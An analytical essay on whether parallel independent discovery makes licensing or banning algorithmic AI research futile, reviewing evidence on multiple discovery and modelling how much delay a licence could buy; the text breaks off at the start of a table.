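# Does independent parallel discovery make licensing algorithmic AI research futile?

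## The futility argument and what a research licence is meant to do

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, such as new neural network designs, new training techniques and better choices of training data. Computing power depends on chips, which governments can count and track. Methods are ideas, and some researchers want governments to control the search for those as well. One tool would be a research licence, a legal permission required to do, fund or publish a defined kind of research. A ban is the extreme case, in which the government never grants the licence.

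One objection is that such a licence would achieve very little, because scientists and engineers so often reach the same idea independently and at about the same time. Such a coincidence is a multiple discovery, or a multiple for short. Set out in steps, the futility argument runs like this:

1. An important algorithmic idea becomes findable once its prerequisites exist: the earlier ideas it builds on, the chips, the data.
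2. Many groups then search for it, or for something close to it.
3. A licence stops some of those groups and leaves others, who work abroad, in secret or in defiance of the law.
4. One of the groups that are left soon finds the idea anyway, so the licence delays little.

The futility argument depends heavily on the word "soon". The prerequisites determine when a search can begin, not how long it takes, and "others are left" is true whether there are three others or thirty thousand.

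The fullest statement of the argument is *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) for their company Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity discovers its technologies more than it chooses them, and that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are right. Their examples include Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. They also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton's view that multiple independent discovery is the normal case in science. For AI, they infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap is short, but it is between the hardware and one company's product, so it does not show two groups finding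 the same algorithm.

Others make parts of the argument without appealing to the history. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), quotes the US Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) because he thought it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Yet his company has floated a global mechanism to slow or pause development, on condition that the leading labs take part and can show that they have slowed, as Scientific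 American reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Some of those critics doubt that the company means it, but the two views are consistent, since a person can think that something is inevitable and still want it to come later.

### Algorithmic progress and the limits of chip control

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets an AI system reach a given ability with less computing power. Researchers measure this computing by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

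The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which Besiroglu and Erdil, of the Mechanize essay, both worked on. The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text, to estimate how fast the computing needed for a fixed score fell. The computing needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year (2^(12/8)), which most writers round to threefold. The ends of the interval correspond to yearly falls of about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

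The threefold figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two similar figures, a guess by Amodei of about fourfold and a separate estimate of threefold. But according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates for pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Progress may also have sped up recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's record of how badly its models predict unseen code, and found that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computing and better data also lower that error, so nobody can convert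 the acceleration directly into a new yearly factor for algorithms.

Even a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is a problem for anyone who wants to govern AI through chips. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If algorithms improve at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take a hundredth of that in about four and a half years (under three or nearly eight at the ends of their interval), and training it will then fall below the monitoring threshold. The authorities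 could lower the thresholds each year to keep up, but they would then have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

If the computing needed to train powerful AI keeps falling, people could eventually do it on home computers. According to *Why a research ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, measures against superintelligence would become onerous and fail sooner if widely available consumer hardware were enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years' progress. Another such jump might come with little warning.

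Some evidence suggests that small machines benefit less than the threefold figure implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an experimental study, found that the gains depend heavily on scale. At the capability of a transformer trained on only 10^15 FLOP, it puts the total gain over an older design at about eightfold for all the innovations tested together. At the scale of 2023's large models, the gains were far bigger, and the switch to the transformer made up 72% of them on a logarithmic scale. Capable AI may therefore take longer to reach home computers than a straight line on a chart suggests. Progress may also depend on a handful of large ideas, in which case a licence's success would depend on those few, and the hundreds of small refinements would hardly matter.

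Limits on training leave algorithmic research unrestricted, and the companies know it. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs hold their models below common limits, based partly on prediction error, until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that prediction error is a useful measure but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One problem Anthropic raised, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A research licence is meant to restrict that research too.

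The dependence also runs the other way. When an algorithm works better with more computing, a growing stock of chips keeps yielding gains from ideas that everybody already has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on computing. This is a serious objection to licensing research without also limiting computing, but it does not depend on multiple discovery.

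### What a licence could cover

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what the legal text might look like. It restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the checking of compliance, and it names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would greatly raise its abilities or greatly cut the computing it needs;
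- methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored sites, or for dodging the FLOP thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays free so long as it does not advance general abilities.

An international technical body then classifies all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the body's review. They must not carry out prohibited research, and must stop anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. The ban also covers funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and supplying the tools and chips for it. The body can revise the boundaries as the field changes.

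Controlled research most resembles a licensing system, although the article requires monitoring rather than prior permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) comes closer to a true licence, since its list of possible checks includes reviewing research plans before work starts and papers before publication. The prohibited research category is a ban. A government could also license experiments without restricting ideas. For example, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* includes an option to ban only AI research that uses a lot of computing, and inspectors would enforce the ban by checking declared machines.

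The futility argument depends partly on whether such rules bind people who rediscover an idea independently. A rival who independently works out a company's trade secret may use it. The main precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, is stricter. It made information about building atomic weapons restricted by default, a doctrine known as "born secret", and the restriction applies even to information that private citizens produce by themselves. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The draft agreement also provides for rediscovery by requiring each country to set up a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries that people make inadvertently.

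Improvements in training data are harder to cover with a research licence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of yearly model recipes and yearly public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that data may matter less in large models, and that much of the benefit of new designs came from making very large training runs possible. Still, a licence that covered only network designs and training algorithms could miss much of what people call algorithmic progress. The wording of Article VIII, "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", might cover data filtering, but a regulator would then have to distinguish restricted methods from routine data cleaning.

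### Three meanings of "futile"

Someone who calls licensing futile may mean that a licence would not prevent the discovery, that it would not delay the discovery much, or that the delay would not justify the burdens of licensing. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one may not support the others.

Suppose that each year there is a one-in-two chance that somebody finds a certain idea. Somebody will eventually find it, after an average wait of two years. If a licence cuts the yearly chance to one in twenty, somebody will still eventually find it, but the average wait will be twenty years. The licence doesn't prevent the discovery, but it delays it by an average of eighteen years. Slower progress matters even when no single idea is delayed for long. For example, if the computing needed for a fixed ability halved every sixteen months instead of every eight, the hundredfold fall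 described above would take almost nine years.

Most of the history that Barnett and colleagues cite is about preventing a technology rather than delaying it. They point to Catholic monarchies that licensed the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the American attempt in the 1990s to hold back strong encryption. All of these failed eventually, but they give a duration only for the encryption effort, which collapsed within five years, and they don't estimate how much it delayed the spread of encryption. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, yet they think that even five years might reduce the risk from AI substantially. Barnett and colleagues also admit that nobody has developed human cloning in the generation since it became feasible, but they answer that one generation is little evidence about technologies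 with quick and large competitive advantages. That may be right about AI, where the advantages are large, but a generation is still a long delay.

Two of those cases also involve copying. Smugglers took the designs of British machines abroad, and encryption software spread over the internet. Ideas about AI can leak just as easily, sometimes through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. But a discovery can't leak until somebody has made it, so a licence that delays the discovery also delays the leak. Multiple discovery is the stronger objection because it applies even when nothing leaks.

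The claim that the delay would be short needs evidence about who would still be searching and how fast they would progress. Scher and colleagues concede that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and Scher and colleagues call the further distance to superintelligence unclear. Six months is therefore a reasonable first guess at the lead a country would give up by licensing research alone, but a poor guess at how long the licence would postpone an idea that nobody has had yet.

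Timing can matter even to someone who accepts that every technology eventually arrives. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago rejects "total technological determinism" and argues that people can still push some technologies ahead of others. Whether a given delay is worthwhile is partly a question of values, so counting simultaneous discoveries cannot settle it. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise this. They argue that nobody can stop full automation, then argue separately that nobody should want to delay it. The second argument rests on medical cures and material abundance and does not mention simultaneous invention. Scher and colleagues list drawbacks of their own proposal: lost benefits from AI, some openings for authoritarian rule, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspections leak secrets, and losses for industry and investors. They would accept these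 drawbacks to gain decades for safety work. Someone who expected the same agreement to yield only six months might reasonably reject it.

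## How often discoveries are made more than once

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus separately, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his telephone patent only a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases in 1922. Merton had 264 by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). Many people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, independently noticed that discoveries are made more than once, according to *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963).

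These lists show that multiples happen, but not how often. A total of 264 multiples would be a large share of a thousand discoveries but a tiny share of a million. The compilers did not try to count discoveries made only once. They also worked from the history of famous discoveries, where historians have looked hardest for rival claimants.

The length of a list also depends on how loosely its compiler describes each discovery. Kelly (2010) quotes a passage about at least six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad, a description that could fit six quite different machines. The light bulb has caused a similar dispute. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* argues that most of the really important inventions were near-simultaneous, and that Edison did not invent the bulb in any meaningful sense because Sawyer and Man had already patented one. IPWatchdog's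 *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) replies that none of the examples it examined was near-simultaneous. The answer depends partly on whether an impractical lamp and a practical one count as the same invention. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* notes that many of the bulbs made before Edison's worked but were no use for lighting a house.

A looser definition of rediscovery, which also counts different methods that achieve the same result, is often better for judging a research licence. Suppose a government blocks one way of halving the computing needed to train a model, and another group finds a different way. The licence has failed to slow progress, even though nobody rediscovered the blocked method. Counts of identical discoveries leave out such substitutes, so they understate the problem for a regulator.

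Independence is just as hard to judge. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. If so, stopping Goodyear would have delayed Hancock too, and the case doesn't support the futility argument. Many cases are less clear. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that arrived at similar mathematics for systems near a tipping point, and counts between six and twelve convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence. It includes neuroscience, for example, only with a qualification, because the neuroscientists had cited the physicist Per Bak.

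### Are singletons only forestalled multiples?

A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or group ever made. Merton thought singletons were the cases that needed special explanation. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a typical singleton is a forestalled multiple, a discovery that others would soon have made if they hadn't stopped looking once the first finder published.

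Merton had some evidence that discoveries are often made more than once. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and later scientists made them again. Scientists also behave as if they expect rivals. They keep early work secret and rush into print to establish a claim, and eminent American scientists in one sample named rivalry as their most frequent motive after curiosity. They would have little reason for any of this if nobody else were likely to make the same discoveries. But Merton believed that, although others would eventually make a genius's discoveries, it would take a considerable number of scientists to do so.

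The claim is hard to test because once a result is published, rivals learn of it and turn to something else. A forestalled multiple and a true singleton therefore look the same in the historical record. The words "in principle" make the claim even harder to test because they set no time limit, so a discovery that somebody would have remade only a century later still counts as a multiple.

A discovery that stayed unmade for decades after all its prerequisites were in place could still count against Merton. So could an idea that scientists on only one side of the Cold War had. Accidental discoveries are also a problem for his view. Lemley thinks that true singletons are few but finds that they often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment, and having many searchers does not guarantee that the right accident will happen soon. The most direct test is to check how often two groups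 are working on the same thing before they publish.

Merton himself wrote in his 1963 paper that discoveries are inevitable only under certain "still poorly identified" conditions. He pointed out that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if their number falls far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

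Merton was warning science funding agencies, which wanted to save money by cutting "wasteful duplication". He feared that if they gave only one or two grants for each problem, they would lose the solution as well as the duplicates. A research licence would deliberately cause the loss that he feared funders would cause by mistake. The Mechanize essay quotes him as an authority on how often multiples occur, but his view of the effect of having fewer searchers is much closer to that of people who favour licensing.

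### Attempts at a census

A full count of repeated discoveries would need a record of everything that people in a field discovered or were trying to discover, and a way to recognise duplicates. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several studies that come close to this. It begins with a survey by Warren Hagstrom, who in the spring of 1966 asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once, and 16% said it had happened more than once.

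The risk on any one project is much lower, because a career contains many projects. Only 1.2% of the scientists Hagstrom surveyed said that somebody had already beaten them on their current one. Clancy assumes that they were on average halfway through their projects, and doubles the figure to get a risk of about 2.5% per project. This is compatible with the career figure, because at that rate a scientist would need about forty projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least one race. The 2.5% may be somewhat low, because scientists who had dropped a project after losing the race would have told Hagstrom about a newer one. The scientists also decided for themselves what counted as the same result.

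Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had far better records. They studied structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished model in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive. The archive normally keeps a model confidential until its authors publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been doing the same work at the same time. Clancy reports that this was true of 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

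Here the "same discovery" means the structure of the same protein or a closely related one. There is good evidence that the teams worked independently, because none could copy a confidential model, although a team may have heard that a rival was at work. The count leaves out teams that gave up before they had a model to deposit. Protein structures are also unusually well-defined targets. Each team can name the protein whose structure it wants, whereas someone trying to train AI models more cheaply knows the goal but not which idea will achieve it. This difference could make duplication either rarer or more common among algorithms than among proteins, and the protein figures are not enough to tell which.

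Painter and colleagues tried to count ideas by tracking new technical words in evolutionary medicine, a field that often borrows concepts from other fields. They built a dictionary of the technical words in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new words between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is probably too high, since one author who used a new word in two papers would count as a multiple, and he guesses the true figure is 2 or 3%. A shared word is also weak evidence of a shared idea, because two papers may borrow the same term for different purposes.

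Michaël Bikard used citations to identify simultaneous discoveries. When scientists credit two papers with the same finding, they tend to cite both inside the same brackets, so he searched the medical database PubMed for pairs that later papers often cited together like this. He found 10,927. The paired papers had similar wording and came out close together, frequently back to back in the same issue, which is one way journals acknowledge a simultaneous discovery. As Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge, the method relies on the scientific custom of sharing credit for a discovery, whereas a patent goes to only one team.

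Bikard's pairs make up less than 0.04% of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed. This understates the true rate, because the method can find a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. Clancy does not know how many papers meet these conditions, but argues that the true rate is well below 3% as long as one in a hundred does. But at one in a hundred the rate would be about 3.7%, and it falls below 3% only if more than about one in eighty qualifies. Bikard's pairs are therefore consistent with both the protein figure and a much lower one.

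The lowest estimate comes from patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two groups applied to patent substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide which had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously treats every one as a case of independent invention, compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from the relevant years, and gets a rate of 0.02%.

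The true rate of parallel invention must be higher than that. An interference required two groups to file, and an inventor who found a rival's patent in the records had good reason not to apply. Clancy therefore also looks at later applications that the patent office rejected because someone else had already had the idea. Examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents from 1999 to 2007 when they rejected later applications between 2008 and 2017. Many of those rejections covered only part of an application, and the applicant could narrow the claims and try again. Clancy estimates that at most 57% were serious enough to defeat the whole application, which would mean that people reinvented up to 8% of the patents over a decade. He puts little weight on this figure. It may include people who copied an invention and hoped the examiner would not notice, and it misses everyone who searched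 first and gave up.

The academic studies mostly suggest that two groups overlap a few per cent of the time while both are at work. They do not measure the chance that somebody else would eventually have found an idea if its discoverer had not, which also depends on how much time is allowed.

### Why important ideas have more finders

Most papers and patents matter very little, so a rate for all of them may be a poor guide to the few that change a field. Potter looked only at those few. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked whether more than one person or group had worked on each. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them (55%), and in 72 cases (38%) more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

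The gap between 55% and 38% comes from Potter's broad definition of an effort. He counted serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's work on making ammonia under high pressure, and workable descriptions of things that nobody built. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have made a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs came across his patent when it went to file its own in 1948. Cases like his show that other people had the idea, but they are weak evidence that someone else was about to build a working device. The 38% figure is therefore more relevant to the futility argument. It still depends on many judgement calls, and Potter generally accepted historians' descriptions of efforts as independent.

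Still, 38% is more than ten times the rate for proteins. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970, and little difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. His explanation is that important problems attract many people, who draw on the same materials and techniques and so tend to reach similar solutions.

Hill and Stein used the protein records to test this more carefully. They built a statistical model to predict how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only facts that scientists could have known before they started, such as how many earlier papers had dealt with the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More groups worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations, and the busiest cluster of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that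 more than one team had solved also got 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. The predicted citations are better evidence than the actual counts, because rival papers on the same protein might draw attention to each other and so raise the counts.

Clancy finds the same pattern elsewhere. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a result, even after allowing for the number of papers they had written. More valuable patents, as measured by, for example, whether the owner keeps paying the renewal fees, more often block a later application. He concludes that the "main trunk" of scientific and technical knowledge is robust, because many people work on the ideas that everyone expects to matter, but that the branches and twigs are not. For most papers and patents, he thinks it quite plausible that nobody would reproduce the work within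 twenty years.

The fragile ideas that ought to interest a regulator are those that unexpectedly turn out to be important. Few people look for them, so if one searcher gives up, it may be a long time before another starts looking. Potter is less sure that such ideas are fragile, because his list includes inventions whose importance became clear only later, and its rate of multiples is still high. But he did not separate these from inventions that people had wanted all along, and he admits that without that comparison his result is weak evidence on this point.

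Everyone in the AI industry knows that a cheaper way to train models would be valuable, so many people are looking for one, which supports the futility argument. But if the best method looks unpromising until somebody makes it work, only a few of them may be trying it, and a licensing requirement that stopped those few could make a big difference.

### Long tails and twin papers

Another way to study multiples is to count how many finders each discovery had. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, that every discovery is equally easy to make, and that one person's success does not affect anyone else's. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare and independent events. If the average is one finder, then out of every 100 possible discoveries about 37 have no finder, 37 have one, 18 have two and 8 have three or more.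 Multiples are common in this model, but so many possible discoveries are missed that a Poisson pattern would be poor support for the view that discoveries are inevitable.

Li and colleagues compared this model with four sets of data: Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and breakthroughs they had picked from a database of over 40 million journal articles. The model fitted none of them. All four had a long tail, meaning that discoveries with many finders were much more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution.

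A long tail has at least two possible causes: some ideas attract far more searchers than others, as the protein records show, and one success can draw other researchers to the same subject. If popular ideas have many separate searchers, a licence that stops one of them changes little. But if the first discovery prompts the others, stopping it may also stop them. Li and colleagues head their chart by saying that multiple discoveries "are not independent", yet conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. A long tail alone does not establish that. The lists by Merton and Simonton contain only multiples, so they can show how pairs compare with triplets but not how many discoveries had one finder or none.

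To find multiples in the database, Li and colleagues used a measure called the disruption index, which indicates whether a paper has replaced the work it was built on. For a given paper, it sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (N_i), those that cite both (N_j), and those that cite only the references (N_k). The index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

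If 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 80 cite only the older work, D is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4. A paper that made all its references obsolete would score 1. Li and colleagues argue that a high score mainly shows that the paper displaced its most-cited reference. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted papers that displaced the same reference as one multiple discovery.

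This measures substitutes more than identical ideas, which makes it relevant to licensing, though it is rough. As evidence that papers displace earlier work on the same problem, Li and colleagues report that high-scoring papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% for random pairs. But they sort all of science into only 292 fields, and two papers in a field as wide as molecular biology may be unrelated. They also checked the ten breakthroughs that a panel of scientists had nominated most often, and found that each had displaced earlier work on the same topic.

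Two papers that displace the same earlier paper are not necessarily independent either. They can appear years apart, and whoever wrote the second may have read the first. Even the main example is doubtful. Li and colleagues point out that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, and that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently rejected the same model that year. But Watson and Crick had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work and had used her measurements. They might have taken longer without her, so the two papers are not independent in the way the futility argument requires. Another example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, is much better because each reached his result about the limits of computation separately.

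*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index also misses some of the clearest multiples. When two rival papers cite each other, each becomes one of the other's references. A later paper that cites both then falls into the group N_j, which lowers each rival's score. In November 1974 two teams, under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and published in the same issue of a journal. Because they cited each other, their papers score −0.11 and −0.64. Without those two citations, the scores would have been 0.085 and 0.80. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass scores −0.27 because he cited a rival paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, which scores 0.15. On these figures, the cut-off that Li and colleagues chose would exclude all four papers.

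Kim and colleagues propose an alternative. They describe each paper by two lists of numbers, one for the work it draws on and one for the work that draws on it. They compute these numbers from random paths through the citation network, much as language software learns a word's meaning from the words around it. If two papers have very similar numbers for the work that draws on them, later scientists have used them in much the same way. The method counts such papers as the same discovery, and it makes little difference whether one cites the other.

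Kim and colleagues applied this method to the journals of the American Physical Society, looking for pairs of papers from the same year whose later influence was most alike. They found 18,417 pairs, which contain about 11% of the papers in the collection. Every paper has to be closest to some other paper, whether or not the two report the same thing, so the 11% is not a rate of multiple discovery. They could not check every pair, so they read the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and judged that 64 of them, or 80%, were simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of those 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, so these cases are not evidence of whether anyone else would have made the discovery.

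That leaves 34 of the 80 papers with a separate rival, which their authors acknowledged in the text or the citations. One team, for example, wrote that it had recently become "aware of similar work" by another group. A remark like that is better evidence of independence than a shared reference, though it rests on the authors' own word. The 34 papers show that physicists sometimes make major discoveries in parallel, but they can't be used to estimate what share of major discoveries are made that way, because Kim and colleagues read only papers that the method had already matched with a possible twin. The method could not match a paper whose twin came out the following January or in another publisher's journal.

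## From the rate of duplication to the length of delay

If a rival is six months behind the first finder of an idea, stopping only the first finder delays the idea by six months. A licence could delay it longer, because it would stop many searchers at once and the rival may be one of them. The delay then depends on how many people are still looking. Even Li and colleagues, who call breakthroughs inevitable, accept that funding and infrastructure shape how and when they happen.

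### How the wait grows as searchers drop out

Suppose that N groups are looking for an idea independently, and that each has the same discovery rate r, its chance per year of finding the idea. Suppose also that r never changes, so a group that has searched for three years is no closer than one that started yesterday. The groups' rates add up to Nr, and the average wait until one of them succeeds is

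average wait = 1/(Nr)

If 20 groups would each make a discovery at a rate of 0.1 a year, their combined rate is 2 a year and the average wait is six months. One group alone would take ten years on average.

If the first finder keeps quiet, the other groups carry on, and the second finder succeeds after a further 1/((N − 1)r) on average. With 20 groups that is 6.3 months, almost the same as the wait for the first finder. This helps because historians can often date both discoveries but seldom know when the search began or how many groups took part. A typical gap of six months implies a total rate of about two discoveries a year, whether there are 20 groups or 200.

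Now let a licence cover a share c of the world's research effort and stop a share d of what it covers. The remaining effort is

q = 1 − cd

and the average wait becomes the old wait divided by q. The size of d depends on evasion, emigration and enforcement, so the values here are only illustrations. If the licence covers 60% of world effort and stops 90% of that, q is 0.46 and the six-month wait becomes about 13 months. The licence has bought seven months. If nearly every country joins and q falls to 0.05, the wait becomes ten years.

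Most of the delay comes from stopping the last few searchers. In this example, cutting effort from 100% to 50% adds six months to the wait, while cutting it from 10% to 5% adds five years. A licence that covers only 60% of world effort leaves at least 40% running, so even perfect enforcement would extend the wait only to 15 months. The model therefore supports the futility argument if only a few countries take part and undermines it if nearly all do.

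These are averages, and the actual dates vary widely by chance. When the average wait is ten years, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that somebody finds the idea in the first year, and an even chance that somebody finds it within seven. A government that wanted to be 90% sure that nobody had found it could count on only about a year. Even a very strict licence therefore gives a government that needs certainty less delay than the average suggests.

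### Allowing for duplicated effort

If two groups are running the same experiments, stopping one of them loses nothing, so halving the number of searchers can reduce the discovery rate by less than the half assumed so far. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes" and represent it with an exponent, λ. A licence that leaves a share q of the effort reduces the rate of progress to q^λ of what it was. Half the effort gives half the progress when λ is 1 and 71% of the progress when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0, the amount of effort makes no difference.

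If λ is 0.5 and q is 0.46, the six-month wait grows to about 9 months instead of 13. If q is 0.05, it grows to about 2.25 years instead of ten. Duplication can therefore remove most of the delay that a strict licence seems to offer.

The exponent comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of fitting it to data:

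growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology (such as software efficiency), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

Estimating λ is difficult because technology and research effort usually rise together. If each researcher achieves less than before, researchers may be duplicating one another's work, or the easy ideas may have gone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how poorly the data distinguish these explanations. Growth in the whole economy implies a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, or about 2.4 if λ is 0.75, an assumption taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Both pairs of values give much the same long-run growth.

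Erdil and colleagues had the same problem with American productivity. Its correlation with the number of researchers is 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative about λ as three unrelated observations would be. The best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would be the strongest form of the futility argument, but this is weak support for it because the data could rule out very little.

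They got a clearer answer from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They compared its gains in efficiency with the number of tests that its developers' shared platform completed each day, and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. A λ of zero fitted significantly worse (p ≈ 0.004). So effort seems to matter in chess software, though with strongly diminishing returns. However, they measured effort in tests rather than people, and developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas.

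Studies of the wider economy also tend to give low figures. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Most of the earlier estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) fall between about 0.1 and 0.5, although one range reaches 0.85. Several of these studies counted patents, and Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can alter the count even when research stays the same. Sequeira and Neves also found higher estimates in studies that measured effort by labour or used instrumental variables, a technique for separating causes from correlations. A licence mainly affects labour, so 0.2 is probably too low here.

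For AI itself, published estimates of λ are much higher and much less certain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average earlier estimates for three subfields and get 1.40. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, perhaps because they can specialise. Chan and colleagues caution that computing power grew over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from chips. Erdil and colleagues put λ for computer vision at 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. They started from a neutral assumption centred on 1 and had only one measurement of progress for each software field they studied this way, which was too little to move their estimate far from that assumption.

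The table shows what each value would do to a six-month wait.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Wait if q = 0.46 | Wait if q = 0.05 |
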